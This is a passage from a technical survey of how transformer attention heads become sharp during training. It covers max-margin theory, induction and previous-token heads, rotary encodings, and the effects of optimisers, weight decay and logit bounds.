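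This result limits how far one can extend the value-softmax model of Varre and colleagues, in which each key trains its own value. In the token-selection model, all positions share one value matrix and the vectors are new in every example, so no position can learn a higher value than the others. Wang and colleagues also use squared error instead of the logistic loss. Their theorem shows that joint training through a softmax need not lead to one-hot attention, but because of these differences, it doesn't prove that the target alone prevents it.

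In this proof, the value matrix and the attention train at the same time, but training still passes through phases. The scale of the values quickly gets close to 1 and then stays in a narrow range. The logit gap grows quickly until the named positions hold a substantial share of the attention, then more slowly. The attention becomes sharp through continued training with small steps, as the distance of the named positions' weights from 1/q shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

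Wang and colleagues start with one-hot position codes, but their main theorem uses random position codes that are only nearly orthogonal and that change during training. In both versions, the attention settles on the q positions specified in the query, so the head only has to match identical codes. A previous-token head has to learn a relation between two different positions, and this task doesn't show how it would.

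But tasks that need several tokens don't always produce heads that attend to several positions. Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on sequences in which each token has two or three parents, with one first-layer head for each parent. Every head learned to attend to a single parent. The task depends on which token came from which parent, and averaging two tokens would lose their order. So the number of positions a head attends to depends on both what information the later layers require and how many heads there are. There is no proof that training divides the parents this way, since identical heads would first have to become different.

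### Training all layers together

In both proofs, the second layer can already make some use of copied tokens when the first layer starts to learn, even though Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second and Bietti and colleagues train it last. Bietti and colleagues achieve this with two gradient steps, while Nichani and colleagues set β₀ above 0 by hand. If β₀ were 0, the second layer would ignore the copies, and the first layer would receive no gradient.

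The freezing experiments in *Birth of a Transformer* show the same dependence. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its associations. Learning the second layer's attention with the first layer frozen was easier than learning the first layer's with the second frozen, but training both together seemed to help. So training one layer at a time reproduces part of the order in which the layers learn when trained together, although it removes the feedback between them.

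*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives a proof that does not divide training into stages. The task presents pairs of items and labels, then repeats one item and asks for its label. The first layer has to copy each item to the label that follows it. All the weights of a simplified two-layer network start at zero and train together under squared error, again on the exact average loss. The paper proves that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional space throughout training, regardless of model size, if the data have suitable rotational symmetry. In experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates grew large, one in each attention layer and one in the output layer, and together they formed an induction head.

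The data fix the offset here. Each item has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The first layer's positional weights can therefore learn only how strongly to attend to the same position vector and how strongly to attend to the swapped one. No trainable parameter corresponds to attending three or five tokens back. The proof explains how a head learns to use a relation between neighbours, but not how it would select this relation over other offsets.

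The same paper provides some evidence about that choice from training a more ordinary transformer, a two-layer attention-only model with separate query and key matrices and trainable embeddings for 32 tokens and 32 positions. The first layer's positional logits were again largest for the position just before the query, though nothing in the architecture favored that offset.

To study timing, the paper allows only the three important numbers to change. Starting from zero, the output number has to change first, because until it does, nothing in the second layer affects the prediction. The second layer's attention can change next, and the first layer receives a gradient only after that. Bietti and colleagues imposed this order, but here it follows from the starting point. The paper proves that the numbers emerge in this order and that the total time grows with the square of the context length,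 so doubling the context takes about four times as long. These results concern when the head appears. The 19-dimensional theorem restricts the form of the weights but sets no minimum size for them, so it doesn't prove that the head becomes sharp.

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form during a short phase of training, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A delay followed by a rapid change fits a circuit whose parts depend on one another to learn, but the timing alone can't confirm any of these proofs.

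Olsson and colleagues tested what the later head needs more directly by changing the architecture. They modified the attention computation to supply the previous token's contribution to the keys, a change they called "smeared keys". Induction could then form within a single layer, without a separate head to fetch the previous token. This supports the view that the task of continuing repeated text creates the need for the previous token, and that a previous-token head is one way to meet it.

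## Whether token-selection theorems apply to fixed offsets

The data can make offset 1 the most useful offset to attend to, and the max-margin theorems describe what gradient descent does when each input has a best token. We can apply the theorems to offsets by replacing tokens with positions. This works exactly for an idealised head, but a real head may break two of the assumptions, because the same offset may not be best in every training example and the head may have too few dimensions to separate all positions.

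### The margin problem with positional keys

Suppose each position j has a positional key kⱼ, and these keys are orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). A query at position t can attend to t positions, including its own. The margin problem is to find the shortest query vector p that makes the previous position's logit exceed every other logit by at least 1.

Any part of p at right angles to the keys would add length without changing a logit, so p is a combination of the keys, and its coefficients are the logits themselves. The unselected positions are interchangeable, so they share one logit b, and the previous position gets b + 1. The squared length is then

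(b + 1)² + (t − 1)b²

which is smallest at b = −1/t. The previous position therefore gets a logit of (t − 1)/t, and every other position gets −1/t. With five visible positions, these are 0.8 and −0.2.

If the query vectors are also orthonormal and training adjusts the merged query-key matrix, each query position has a separate problem, and the solution is a previous-token head. Positions simplify the theory in one respect, because the same keys recur in every example. If the token scores also recur, all the examples for one query position amount to a single input. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a single input reaches the global max-margin direction, provided the competing tokens have equal scores.

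The solution gives the testable prediction that all unselected positions should have equal logits. In a head that attends to the previous token, the token two back should have the same logit as the token 200 back. However, the theorems concern only the direction of the weights, so differences between unselected logits need only become small relative to the previous token's lead. Suppose the previous token has a score of 1, the token two back 0.9 and all others 0. Under a linear loss with freely trained logits, the difference between two unselected logits approaches the logarithm of the ratio of their shortfalls from the best score. The token two back falls short by 0.1 and the others by 1, so its logit ends up ln 10 ≈ 2.3 above theirs. That difference is small once the previous token leads by 50, but large if training stops at a lead of 4.

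When all the other positions have equal logits, a fixed gap also gives the previous token less attention in longer contexts. With a gap of 5, the previous token gets 94% of the attention among ten visible positions, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000.

The derivation uses the Frobenius norm. If training adjusts queries and keys separately, the relevant norm is the nuclear norm, and the solution changes because the masked logits count towards the norm even though they never affect attention. With three positions, the table of logits derived above has a nuclear norm of 1.32, while another table that meets the same constraints has a nuclear norm of 1.22. The visible unselected logits are still equal in the second table, but this case doesn't show what happens in longer contexts.

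Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) show in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* that when attention depends only on a trainable table of positions, optimisation favours solutions of approximately minimum norm. Their model uses linear attention, without a softmax, so it has no one-hot limit to approach.

### When examples disagree about the best position

Because positional keys are the same in every example, a query vector that ranks position A above B in one example does so in all of them. If the best position varies between examples, the data are not separable and the margin problem has no solution.

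Consider a head with two positions, fixed values and the logistic loss. In half the examples, A has a token score of 2 and B has 0. In the other half, A has 0 and B has 1. If a is the attention on A, the average loss is

½ log(1 + exp(−2a)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−(1 − a)))

| Attention on A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 |
| 0.67 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

The loss is lowest when the attention weight on A is about 0.67, a logit gap of 0.69. Beyond that point, more attention on A reduces the loss on the A examples only slightly, because the model already classifies them fairly confidently, and increases the loss on the B examples by more. Gradient descent converges to this mixture, and longer training would not sharpen the head.

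The shape of the loss affects sharpness only when the examples disagree, as they do here. A's average score over the examples is 1 and B's is 0.5, so training with a linear loss would put all the attention on A.

If A is the better position in at least 68% of these examples, the logistic loss is still lowest with all the attention on A, and the logit gap again grows without bound. So, at least with this loss, the requirement that one position be best in every example is stronger than necessary for a one-hot limit.

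A head can also avoid the conflict by using token content as well as position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the sequence. A pure fixed-offset head ignores content, so it must use one compromise for all contexts.

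### Hard retrieval and soft composition

In larger problems, some tokens may be in conflict while others are never useful. Tarzanagh and colleagues proposed that the query-key matrix then has one part that grows without bound and another that stays finite. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for next-token prediction and calls the two parts "hard retrieval" and "soft composition".

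The model has one attention layer and predicts the next token, using the last token as the query. Training changes only the merged query-key matrix W. The output weights are fixed so that each copy of the correct next token scores 1 and every other token scores 0. The correct token always occurs somewhere in the input, and the loss is −log of the total attention on its copies.

Li and colleagues summarise the training data in a graph for each last token, with an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the same input. If a path leads from one token to another but not back, the first has strict priority over the second. Tokens that can all reach one another form a strongly connected component. The margin problem requires tokens in the same component to have equal logits, and a token with strict priority over another to have a logit at least 1 higher.

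Suppose that every input consists of "tea", "cake" and "please", in that order. The next word is "tea" in two thirds of the examples and "cake" in the rest. Arrows run both ways between "tea" and "cake", and from both of them to "please". During gradient descent the weights approach

W ≈ C · W_hard + W_soft

where C goes to infinity. The hard part takes all the attention away from "please". The soft part minimises −⅔ log s − ⅓ log(1 − s), where s is the attention on "tea", which gives s = 2/3 and a permanent logit gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 over "cake".

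The loss is convex in W under these assumptions, so the result holds from any starting point. In simulations on 100 random data sets with a vocabulary of six, the trained weights had a correlation of about 0.987 with the predicted direction after 4,000 steps of normalised gradient descent. The finite part was within 0.01 of its predicted value.

The keys in this model stand for words, and the model has no positional term. The natural analogue for a fixed-offset head is a graph of offsets, with an arrow from the best offset in each example to all the others. If the best offset is always 1 or 2, the hard part suppresses everything farther back, and the soft part sets a finite ratio between offsets 1 and 2. If every offset is best in some example, they all form one group, so the hard part is zero and no logit gap diverges.

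Under the loss of Li and colleagues, even rare exceptions keep the gap finite, because the loss is infinite when the correct token gets no attention. If offset 1 is right in 99% of examples and offset 2 in 1%, the best weights are 0.99 and 0.01, which correspond to a score gap of about 4.6. The logistic loss in the earlier example stays finite at zero attention, so the gap could grow without bound even with exceptions in almost a third of the cases. A head in a language model is probably closer to the logistic case, since other heads and layers can supply the right answer when this head misses it.

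When Li and colleagues allowed more general output weights, the result also depended on the loss. Gradient descent selected one token per sequence with squared error, but could select several with cross-entropy. A trained head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 may therefore have reached its optimum, rather than having stopped training too early.

### More positions than dimensions

The derivation with orthonormal keys also requires at least as many dimensions as positions. A head of dimension 64 can have at most 64 mutually orthogonal keys, but a context of 1,024 tokens would need 1,024.

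Selecting one position is possible with far fewer dimensions, because the selected key only has to lie outside the set of weighted averages of the competing keys. Every point on a circle meets this condition, so two dimensions are enough to rank any position first. But the margin is tiny. If 1,024 keys are evenly spaced around a circle and the query points straight at one of them, that key's logit L exceeds those of its nearest neighbours by L(1 − cos(2π/1,024)) ≈ 0.000019L. A gap of 10 would need L to be about 530,000. For comparison, if a 64-dimensional query and key point the same way and all their entries have size 1, the logit is 64/√64 = 8.

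Using all 64 dimensions greatly reduces the scale needed. If the 1,024 unit-length keys point in random directions, the largest dot product between a given key and the others is typically about 0.4. The gap to the nearest other key is then about 0.6 times the scale, so a scale of 17 is enough for a gap of 10.

In a long context, such a head can't give all the unselected positions equal logits. For n positions, a logit table with the previous-token pattern and equal visible logits elsewhere in each row has rank at least n − 2, whatever values the masked entries take. The logits of a 64-dimensional head form a table of rank at most 64, so the exact pattern is impossible beyond 66 positions. No training method could make the unselected logits equal in a longer context, so unequal logits there are not evidence against a max-margin bias.

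### Selecting an offset by rotation

Many current language models use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. The pairs turn at different speeds, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian in the original design. The dot product of a rotated query and key depends on their offset but not on their absolute positions. If the vectors before rotation are the same for all tokens, the logit at offset x is a sum of cosines,

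z(x) = Σ A_c cos(f_c x + φ_c)

where f_c is the speed, or frequency, of pair c. Training can change the amplitudes A_c and the phases φ_c, but the frequencies are fixed in advance.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without any positional encoding cannot attend reliably to the previous token. If a sequence repeats one token, all the keys are identical and receive equal weight. In deeper layers, though, the causal mask could in principle supply positional information. With RoPE, rotating the query back by one position aligns it exactly with the previous key. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough scale then brings the weight on that key as close to 1 as desired.

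The same method works for every offset, since for any nonzero query and any distance there is a key that makes the logit largest at that distance. Offset 3 is no harder to express than offset 1, so the encoding alone doesn't explain why so many heads attend to the previous token.

A single frequency can't reliably select the previous token. At 1 radian per token, a query aligned with the previous token gives it a logit advantage of 0.46 times the scale over the next token back. But 44 radians are almost exactly seven full turns, so its advantage over the token 44 positions further back is only 0.00016 times the scale. Even at a scale of 22, which raises the first gap to 10, the previous token and the one 44 positions further back would get practically the same weight. To tell them apart, the head has to combine several frequencies. The following table gives the logit gap between the previous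 token and tokens further back, using the fastest frequencies of a 64-dimensional head (1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 radians per token) with equal amplitudes that add up to a scale of 1.

| Frequencies | 1 further back | 6 further back | 25 further back | 44 further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.00016 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

The second frequency separates the token 44 positions back but not the one 25 back, because it is so close to three quarters that both pairs return to nearly their starting angles together. Four frequencies separate all of these tokens, but they leave a smaller gap to the immediate neighbour because the slower pairs barely turn in one step.

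The margin problem carries over to this setting, with rotated copies of one key replacing the orthonormal keys. With a single frequency of 1 radian per token, keys of length 1 and offsets 0 to 7, the key at offset 7 is only 0.28 radians from the key at offset 1. A query pointing directly at the offset 1 key needs a length of 25 to make its logit 1 higher than offset 7's. The max-margin query points 0.36 radians away from the offset 1 key, on the side opposite offset 7, and needs a length of only 7.4. The logits at offsets 2 and 7 are then both exactly 1 below the previous token's, while the logit at offset 0 is 5.4 below. So for rotary heads, the theory predicts equal logits only for the few offsets that are hardest to separate, and these can include distant ones.

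### What trained rotary heads do

In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that most heads rely mainly on the slow rotations. Heads with purely positional patterns, including a previous-token head in the first layer, instead used the fastest rotations, in a way that closely resembled the construction in their proof. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) tests the role of frequency causally. Changing which frequencies the heads could access changed how well the transformer performed on purely positional and purely symbolic tasks.

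*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines fixed-offset heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, counting a head if its average weight on one offset is at least 0.1. For heads with offsets from 0 to 4, the queries or the keys hardly varied between tokens before rotation. In each model, one direction accounted on average for more than 90% of the squared size of at least one of the two, so the sum-of-cosines formula is a fair approximation for these heads. On sequences of random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their usual weight on the preferred offset, so the pattern hardly depends on meaningful text. Leaving six of the fastest pairs unrotated reduced the weight on that offset more than doing the same to medium or slow pairs.

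They also prove that gradient descent can produce such a head. In their data, each label follows its item, as in the induction tasks of the previous section. Their model has two layers, and they train the first before the second. The first layer uses only a component that all token vectors share, so every token has the same query before rotation. Training this layer amounts to training a single vector, as in the simplest max-margin model.

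The proof assumes that the cosines of the relevant frequencies sum to a constant plus a spike at one offset, with a small error. This is the equal-logit pattern again, as a condition on the encoding. Cheng and colleagues checked this assumption by summing the cosines of the frequencies that the trained heads use most, and the sums looked like a spike. But they gave every frequency the same amplitude, whereas a trained head can weight them differently. The check supports the claim that the frequencies can produce a spike, but it is weaker evidence about the logits that the heads learned.

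Measured attention is less tidy. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, studied a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B that makes real use of only 7 of its 64 frequencies. Its attention was strongest at offset 1 but leaked onto many larger offsets, where the rotations nearly line up again. They call the resulting stripes in the attention map "ghost" sub-diagonals. Nearby offsets were unequal too. At the 90th percentile, the weights at offsets 1, 2 and 4 were 0.142, 0.040 and 0.011, so offset 2 led offset 4 by about the same ratio as offset 1 led offset 2. (This comparison is rough, because each percentile may come from a different query.)

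These measurements rule out the simple equal-logit pattern for this head, but that pattern was already impossible with 4,096 positions and 128 dimensions. The rotary version of the margin problem allows ghosts. Testing that version would mean checking whether the highest ghosts have the same logit gap as the closest neighbours, and whether that gap is as wide as the frequencies permit.

Du and colleagues also prove that ghosts are unavoidable in a long enough context. If the query and key before rotation are the same at all positions, then for any tolerance, infinitely many offsets have logits within that tolerance of the highest one. This is consistent with the theorem of Barbero and colleagues, who fix the context length first and then choose a scale large enough for it, whereas Du and colleagues fix the scale and let the context grow. Their upper bound on the distance at which ghosts appear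 grows exponentially with the number of frequencies in use, so ghosts can appear much sooner in a head with seven active frequencies than in one that uses all 64.

To test whether models need the extra attention, Du and colleagues removed each frequency's contribution to the logit beyond its first full turn, which eliminated the ghosts. Without retraining, the average score on a set of long-context tasks rose in four of five models, including by 4.3 points in Qwen3-8B, but fell by 3 points in Llama3.1-8B. The change applied to every head, so these scores can't isolate the effect on previous-token heads, but they suggest that much of the leakage is a side effect of the encoding rather than something needed to fit the data.

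In a smaller experiment on attention to nearby tokens, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on number sequences in which each term depends on the four before it, then doubled the context from 2,048 to 4,096 terms. The ordinary rotary model retained 76.7% of the attention it had given nearby terms in the shorter context, and the pruned model retained 82.8%. Removing the repeated rotations therefore prevented only about a quarter of the loss. The rest may be due to the larger number of keys, each of which takes a small share of the softmax.

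## Whether real training can reach the one-hot limit

Even if a head's positional encoding allows logit gaps of any size, the head would need infinitely many training steps to become exactly one-hot. Real training also differs from the theorems in its optimiser, its weight decay and often in a built-in bound on the logits. Most of these differences prevent attention from reaching the one-hot limit but leave it concentrated, though a few can stop it from concentrating at all.

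### How long concentration takes

Take the earlier example with fixed token scores, now with n keys. One key's score exceeds the others' by D, the loss is linear, and gradient flow trains the logits directly. Let g be the useful key's logit gap and a its attention weight, so a = exp(g)/(exp(g) + n − 1). The useful logit receives the push a(1 − a)D. The pushes sum to zero, so each of the other logits receives −a(1 − a)D/(n − 1). The gap grows at the difference between the two:

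dg/dt = a(1 − a)D · n/(n − 1) = nD·exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1)²

Integrating from a gap of 0 gives the time needed to reach any gap:

nDt = (exp(g) − 1) + 2(n − 1)g + (n − 1)²(1 − exp(−g))

For D = 1 the times are as follows.

| Attention on the useful key | Time with 8 keys | Time with 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.4 | 1,012 |
| 90% | 21 | 1,025 |
| 99% | 104 | 1,120 |
| 99.9% | 896 | 2,024 |
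| 99.99% | 8,775 | 11,019 |

Late in training the first term dominates, so exp(g) is close to nDt. The gap then grows like ln t, the attention on wrong keys shrinks like 1/t, and each further nine takes about ten times as long. Strong concentration comes early, and exact one-hot attention never comes. (A computer does eventually round the top weight to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic with eight keys this would happen at a time of about 29 million.)

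With 1,000 keys, attention to the useful key grows slowly at first. The key starts with 0.1% of the attention and gets a correspondingly small gradient, so it takes 1,012 units of time to reach 50%. It then takes only 13 more to reach 90%.

A learning-rate schedule rescales time in these equations. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the run has half the effective time it would have if the rate stayed constant. Late in training, this doubles the attention on wrong keys, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%. A rate that falls like 1/t slows sharpening much more, because effective time then grows like ln t and the gap like ln ln t.

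The linear loss is also a favourable case because its slope is constant. Under squared error, the error shrinks as misplaced attention shrinks, which weakens the gradient a second time. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* proves that, in its minimal model, the norm of the query-key matrix grows like ½ ln t. With the usual margin of 1, the attention on wrong keys then shrinks like 1/√t, so each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as long. The scan-and-snap slowdown has a similar cause, in that the decoder has already fitted the data.

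### Step sizes that adapt to the gradient

If a shrinking gradient causes the delay, dividing each step by the gradient's size should remove it. Normalised gradient descent does this, and in the eight-key example it widens the gap at a constant rate of √(8/7) ≈ 1.07. Attention reaches 90% at time 3.9, 99% at 6.1 and 99.9% at 8.3, so each tenfold cut in the remaining attention now takes about the same time. These times can't be compared with those in the table because the units differ.

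Vasudeva and colleagues prove that an attention layer with fixed values behaves in the same way, under the conditions on the data described earlier. The norm of the query-key matrix W grows in proportion to t. Its distance from the max-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4), and after an initial period the optimal token's weight is at least

1 / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−ηt / (8B²Λ²)))

where T is the number of tokens, η the step size, B the largest token norm and Λ the length of the hard-margin solution. With η = 0.1, B = 1 and Λ = 2, this guarantees a further nine about every 740 steps. Attention can therefore be one-hot for practical purposes while the direction of the weights is still settling. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step reaches the same direction under the same conditions. For locally optimal tokens, *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* proves only a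 logarithmic rate for ordinary gradient descent.

The t^(−3/4) result also covers the Polyak step size, which is the excess loss divided by twice the squared norm of the gradient. Gradient descent with this step size was the fastest method in the synthetic experiments of Vasudeva and colleagues, followed by normalised descent and then ordinary gradient descent. But they capped the step size for stability, and once it reaches the cap, the method becomes ordinary gradient descent and slows down.

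The guarantee is much weaker when the output weights are trained too. The proof requires an extra factor of 1/(t + 1) in the step size for W, so the norm of W grows only like log t, and the bound on its distance from the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, up to a chosen tolerance. The simulations of joint training omitted this factor, and normalised descent was again faster than ordinary gradient descent.

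Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on two text-classification data sets. Training with normalised or Polyak steps was much faster than with plain stochastic gradient descent and about as fast as with Adam. On image data, normalised steps were slower. These comparisons are based on the loss, so they don't show that attention also sharpened faster.

### What weight decay changes

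Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. If it acts on the free logits with strength λ, it adds the term −λg to the gap equation. As the gap g widens, the gradient term that increases it shrinks exponentially while the decay term grows, so the two balance at a finite gap.

Transformers have no free logits to decay. They train query and key matrices, and decay acts on each. The simplest version gives the useful key a logit kq, where k and q are single trainable numbers that start equal, and gives the other keys a logit of 0. Then

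dk/dt = q·a(1 − a)D − λk

and likewise for q. Since k = q, the balance is a(1 − a)D = λ, from which the size of the gap has dropped out. The pull on the gap is weaker here because decaying two factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty, which grows in proportion to the gap. A penalty on the free logits grows with its square. With eight keys and D = 1, attention stops at these values:

| Decay λ | Free logits | Separate k and q |
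|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.4% | 88.7% |
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With weight decay, the gap in attention scores settles at a finite value instead of growing without bound. Cutting the decay tenfold adds roughly 2 to the gap, and attention approaches one-hot only as the decay goes to zero.

Separate factors can also stop attention from starting to concentrate. Near k = q = 0, the factors grow only if a(1 − a)D exceeds λ, and with even attention that product is about D/n. With 1,000 keys and D = 1, it is about 0.001, so a decay of 0.01 shrinks both factors to zero and attention stays even. The same decay would keep an already sharp head at 99%. A real head may avoid this problem because its matrices start at random values well away from zero and its token scores can be larger.

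### Adam, sign descent and Muon

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam resembles sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step. Like normalised descent, sign descent widens the gap at a constant rate in the eight-key example.

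It heads in a different direction, however, because sign descent favours the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm (largest absolute entry), whereas gradient descent favours the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. In the earlier three-token example, with the optimal key at (−0.1, 1) and the others at (0, 0) and (1, 0), every update to p has a negative first entry and a positive second one. Sign descent from zero therefore moves straight along (−1, 1), which is also the direction of the ℓ∞ solution, while gradient descent turns towards (−0.1, 1). Both heads are sharp at length 10, where the sign-descent direction leaves 0.04% of the attention on the wrong tokens and the Euclidean one leaves 0.006%.

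Whether Adam really shares the bias of sign descent depends on the learning-rate schedule, as Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, prove for homogeneous models. In these models, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the depth of a simple network. The learning rate follows t^α:

- If α is below 1/L − 1, so that the rate falls quickly, Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin.
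- If α lies between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2, it still does so, provided that the gradient's direction converges and every weight keeps a share of it.
- If α is above 1/L − 1/2, no fixed norm describes the outcome. Adam then maximises a weighted Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the run, so different starting points can lead to different directions.

The last case covers a constant learning rate for any L above 2. It arises because Adam's average of squared gradients can't fall faster than its decay rate allows. When the gradients shrink quickly, the large ones from early training keep dominating that average and permanently fix the relative step sizes of the weights.

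In the second and third cases, apart from the lower boundary, the same memory also determines how fast the loss eventually falls. Whatever the schedule, the loss decays exponentially at a rate of −½ ln β₂ per step, where β₂ is the memory parameter. With β₂ = 0.999, this is a tenfold drop about every 4,600 steps. These results assume that Adam's small stability constant is zero. In tests on three-layer image classifiers with the usual value of 10⁻⁸, the constant eventually dominated and shifted Adam towards the ordinary Euclidean margin, but the differences between schedules persisted to the end of training.

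These results do not transfer directly to softmax attention, which is not homogeneous, but the analogy is suggestive. Attention logits have degree 2 in the separate query and key matrices, and late in training the excess loss shrinks exponentially with the gap, as it does in the homogeneous models. If the analogy holds, L = 2 and a constant learning rate would be exactly on the boundary between the second and third cases.

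The direction Adam converges to can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data on which Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction with one example per step, but to the ℓ∞ max-margin direction with the full data set. It is therefore uncertain in which direction a language model's attention weights would grow under Adam.

Attention itself has been proved to approach the one-hot limit in one setting, which uses sign descent and separate query and key matrices. In *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction*) train a softmax layer on inputs of two tokens. One token carries the label and the other is strong random noise. Queries and keys both grow in proportion to the training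 time t, so the logits, which are their products, grow like t². When the noise token provides the query, its attention to the informative token falls roughly like exp(−ct²), for a constant c. Later the informative token also attends to the noise, which ends up with all the attention.

The model has memorised the noise in its training examples, so its training loss falls exponentially but its test loss stays high. Adam behaved similarly in the experiments, though at its usual momentum settings it skipped part of the last stage. Sign-based updates therefore still concentrate attention, and may do so faster, but they can concentrate it on a useless token. This is less likely for a positional head trained on a lot of text, because positional keys recur in every example, while each noise vector in the proof appears in only one.

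Some recent language models have partly replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and makes the singular values of the update nearly equal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the network. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes splitting the query weights by head before each Muon update, which gives every head its own scaling. A head whose gradient has become small may still receive a full-sized update, so the flat region of the softmax would slow its training less.

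*Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) bounds the attention on the correct token along a separating direction scaled by r. If the correct token and seven competitors each occur once, the bound is 1/(1 + 7exp(−r)), which is 95.5% at r = 5 and 99.97% at r = 10. With Muon too, then, softmax attention reaches the one-hot limit only at infinite scale. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves rates of margin maximisation for linear models and leaves self-attention to future work.

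Weight decay also works differently with these optimisers. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient step. As Gronich and Vardi summarise, Xie and Li (2024) showed that AdamW's limit points satisfy the optimality conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight. For pure sign updates the bound is 1/λ, because a weight that always moves in the same direction stops growing at that size, where decay cancels the step. In the example with a logit kq and λ = 0.1, k and q both approach 10 and the logit approaches 100, which makes attention one-hot for any practical purpose. Gradient descent with the same decay stopped at 88.7%.

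Real training with AdamW probably falls between these values. When gradients change sign from batch to batch, their running average is small relative to their typical size, so AdamW takes smaller steps and weight decay balances them well below the bound. Near one-hot attention, the useful gradient is tiny, so noise is likely to dominate it.

### Whether weights keep growing in practice

All of the limit theorems need the attention weights to grow without bound. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, checked for growth in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, and found that the parameter norm grew in proportion to √t throughout pretraining. The norm also grew in smaller models trained with AdamW. Weight decay in the standard range did not prevent this growth, though larger values could.

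If the query and key matrices grew like √t without changing direction, the logits would grow like t, because they depend on the product of the two. This is consistent with later reports, cited in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), that the largest attention logit often grows almost linearly during training. Both rates are much faster than the logarithmic growth that gradient flow predicts.

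But a growing norm is not evidence of margin maximisation. In the max-margin theorems, the updates eventually line up with the weights. In T5, the cosine between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early on and then fell towards 0, so the steps were nearly perpendicular to the weights. Perpendicular steps also increase the norm, much as a random walk drifts away from its origin. Merrill and colleagues found that this kind of growth matches the √t curve under T5's learning-rate schedule, whereas aligned updates would allow the norm to grow much faster.

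They then measured how close the trained networks were to their infinite-norm limits by multiplying all the weights by 1,000 and comparing the internal representations before and after. The cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for RoBERTa and 1.00 for the small models. In small models trained on newspaper text, the heads fell into two main groups. One attended to about one position and the other to about 41, roughly the average number of visible tokens. Keys tied for the highest score share the attention however large the weights become, so norm growth alone can't explain why a head is sharp.

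More recent measurements show that growth depends on the stage of training. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that query and key weight norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed by less than 0.05% during fine-tuning. The largest logit was already about 4,800 before fine-tuning. It came from attention-sink heads, whose logits are large because of bias terms in the queries and keys. Large logits can overstate sharpness, because a bias that raises all of a query's logits equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

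### Models that bound their logits

Large logits can make training unstable. In *QUEST* (2026), a vision transformer with standard attention crashed after about 20,000 iterations as its largest logits and its query and key norms rose rapidly. Developers have responded with methods that control the logits directly.

Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key so that its entries have a root mean square of 1. A vector of d entries then has length √d, and usually a learned gain multiplies each entry afterwards. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) derives the resulting bound:

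|z| ≤ (largest product of a query gain and a key gain) × √d

With 64 entries and all gains equal to 1, no logit can exceed 8. If the query points in the same direction as the selected key and the competing keys are at right angles to it, the gap is also 8. Whether this gap is large enough to make attention nearly one-hot depends on the length of the context.

| Visible keys | Attention on the selected key at a gap of 8 | Gap needed for 99% |
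|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 96.8% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 13.8 |

So fixed gains of 1 would remove the infinite limit and, in long contexts, much of the concentration. Learned gains largely remove this restriction. *Shortcut Before Circuit* starts both gains at 2, which raises the bound for 64 entries to 32, and training can raise it further. If the gains are unconstrained, the infinite limit remains possible because they can grow in place of the matrices.

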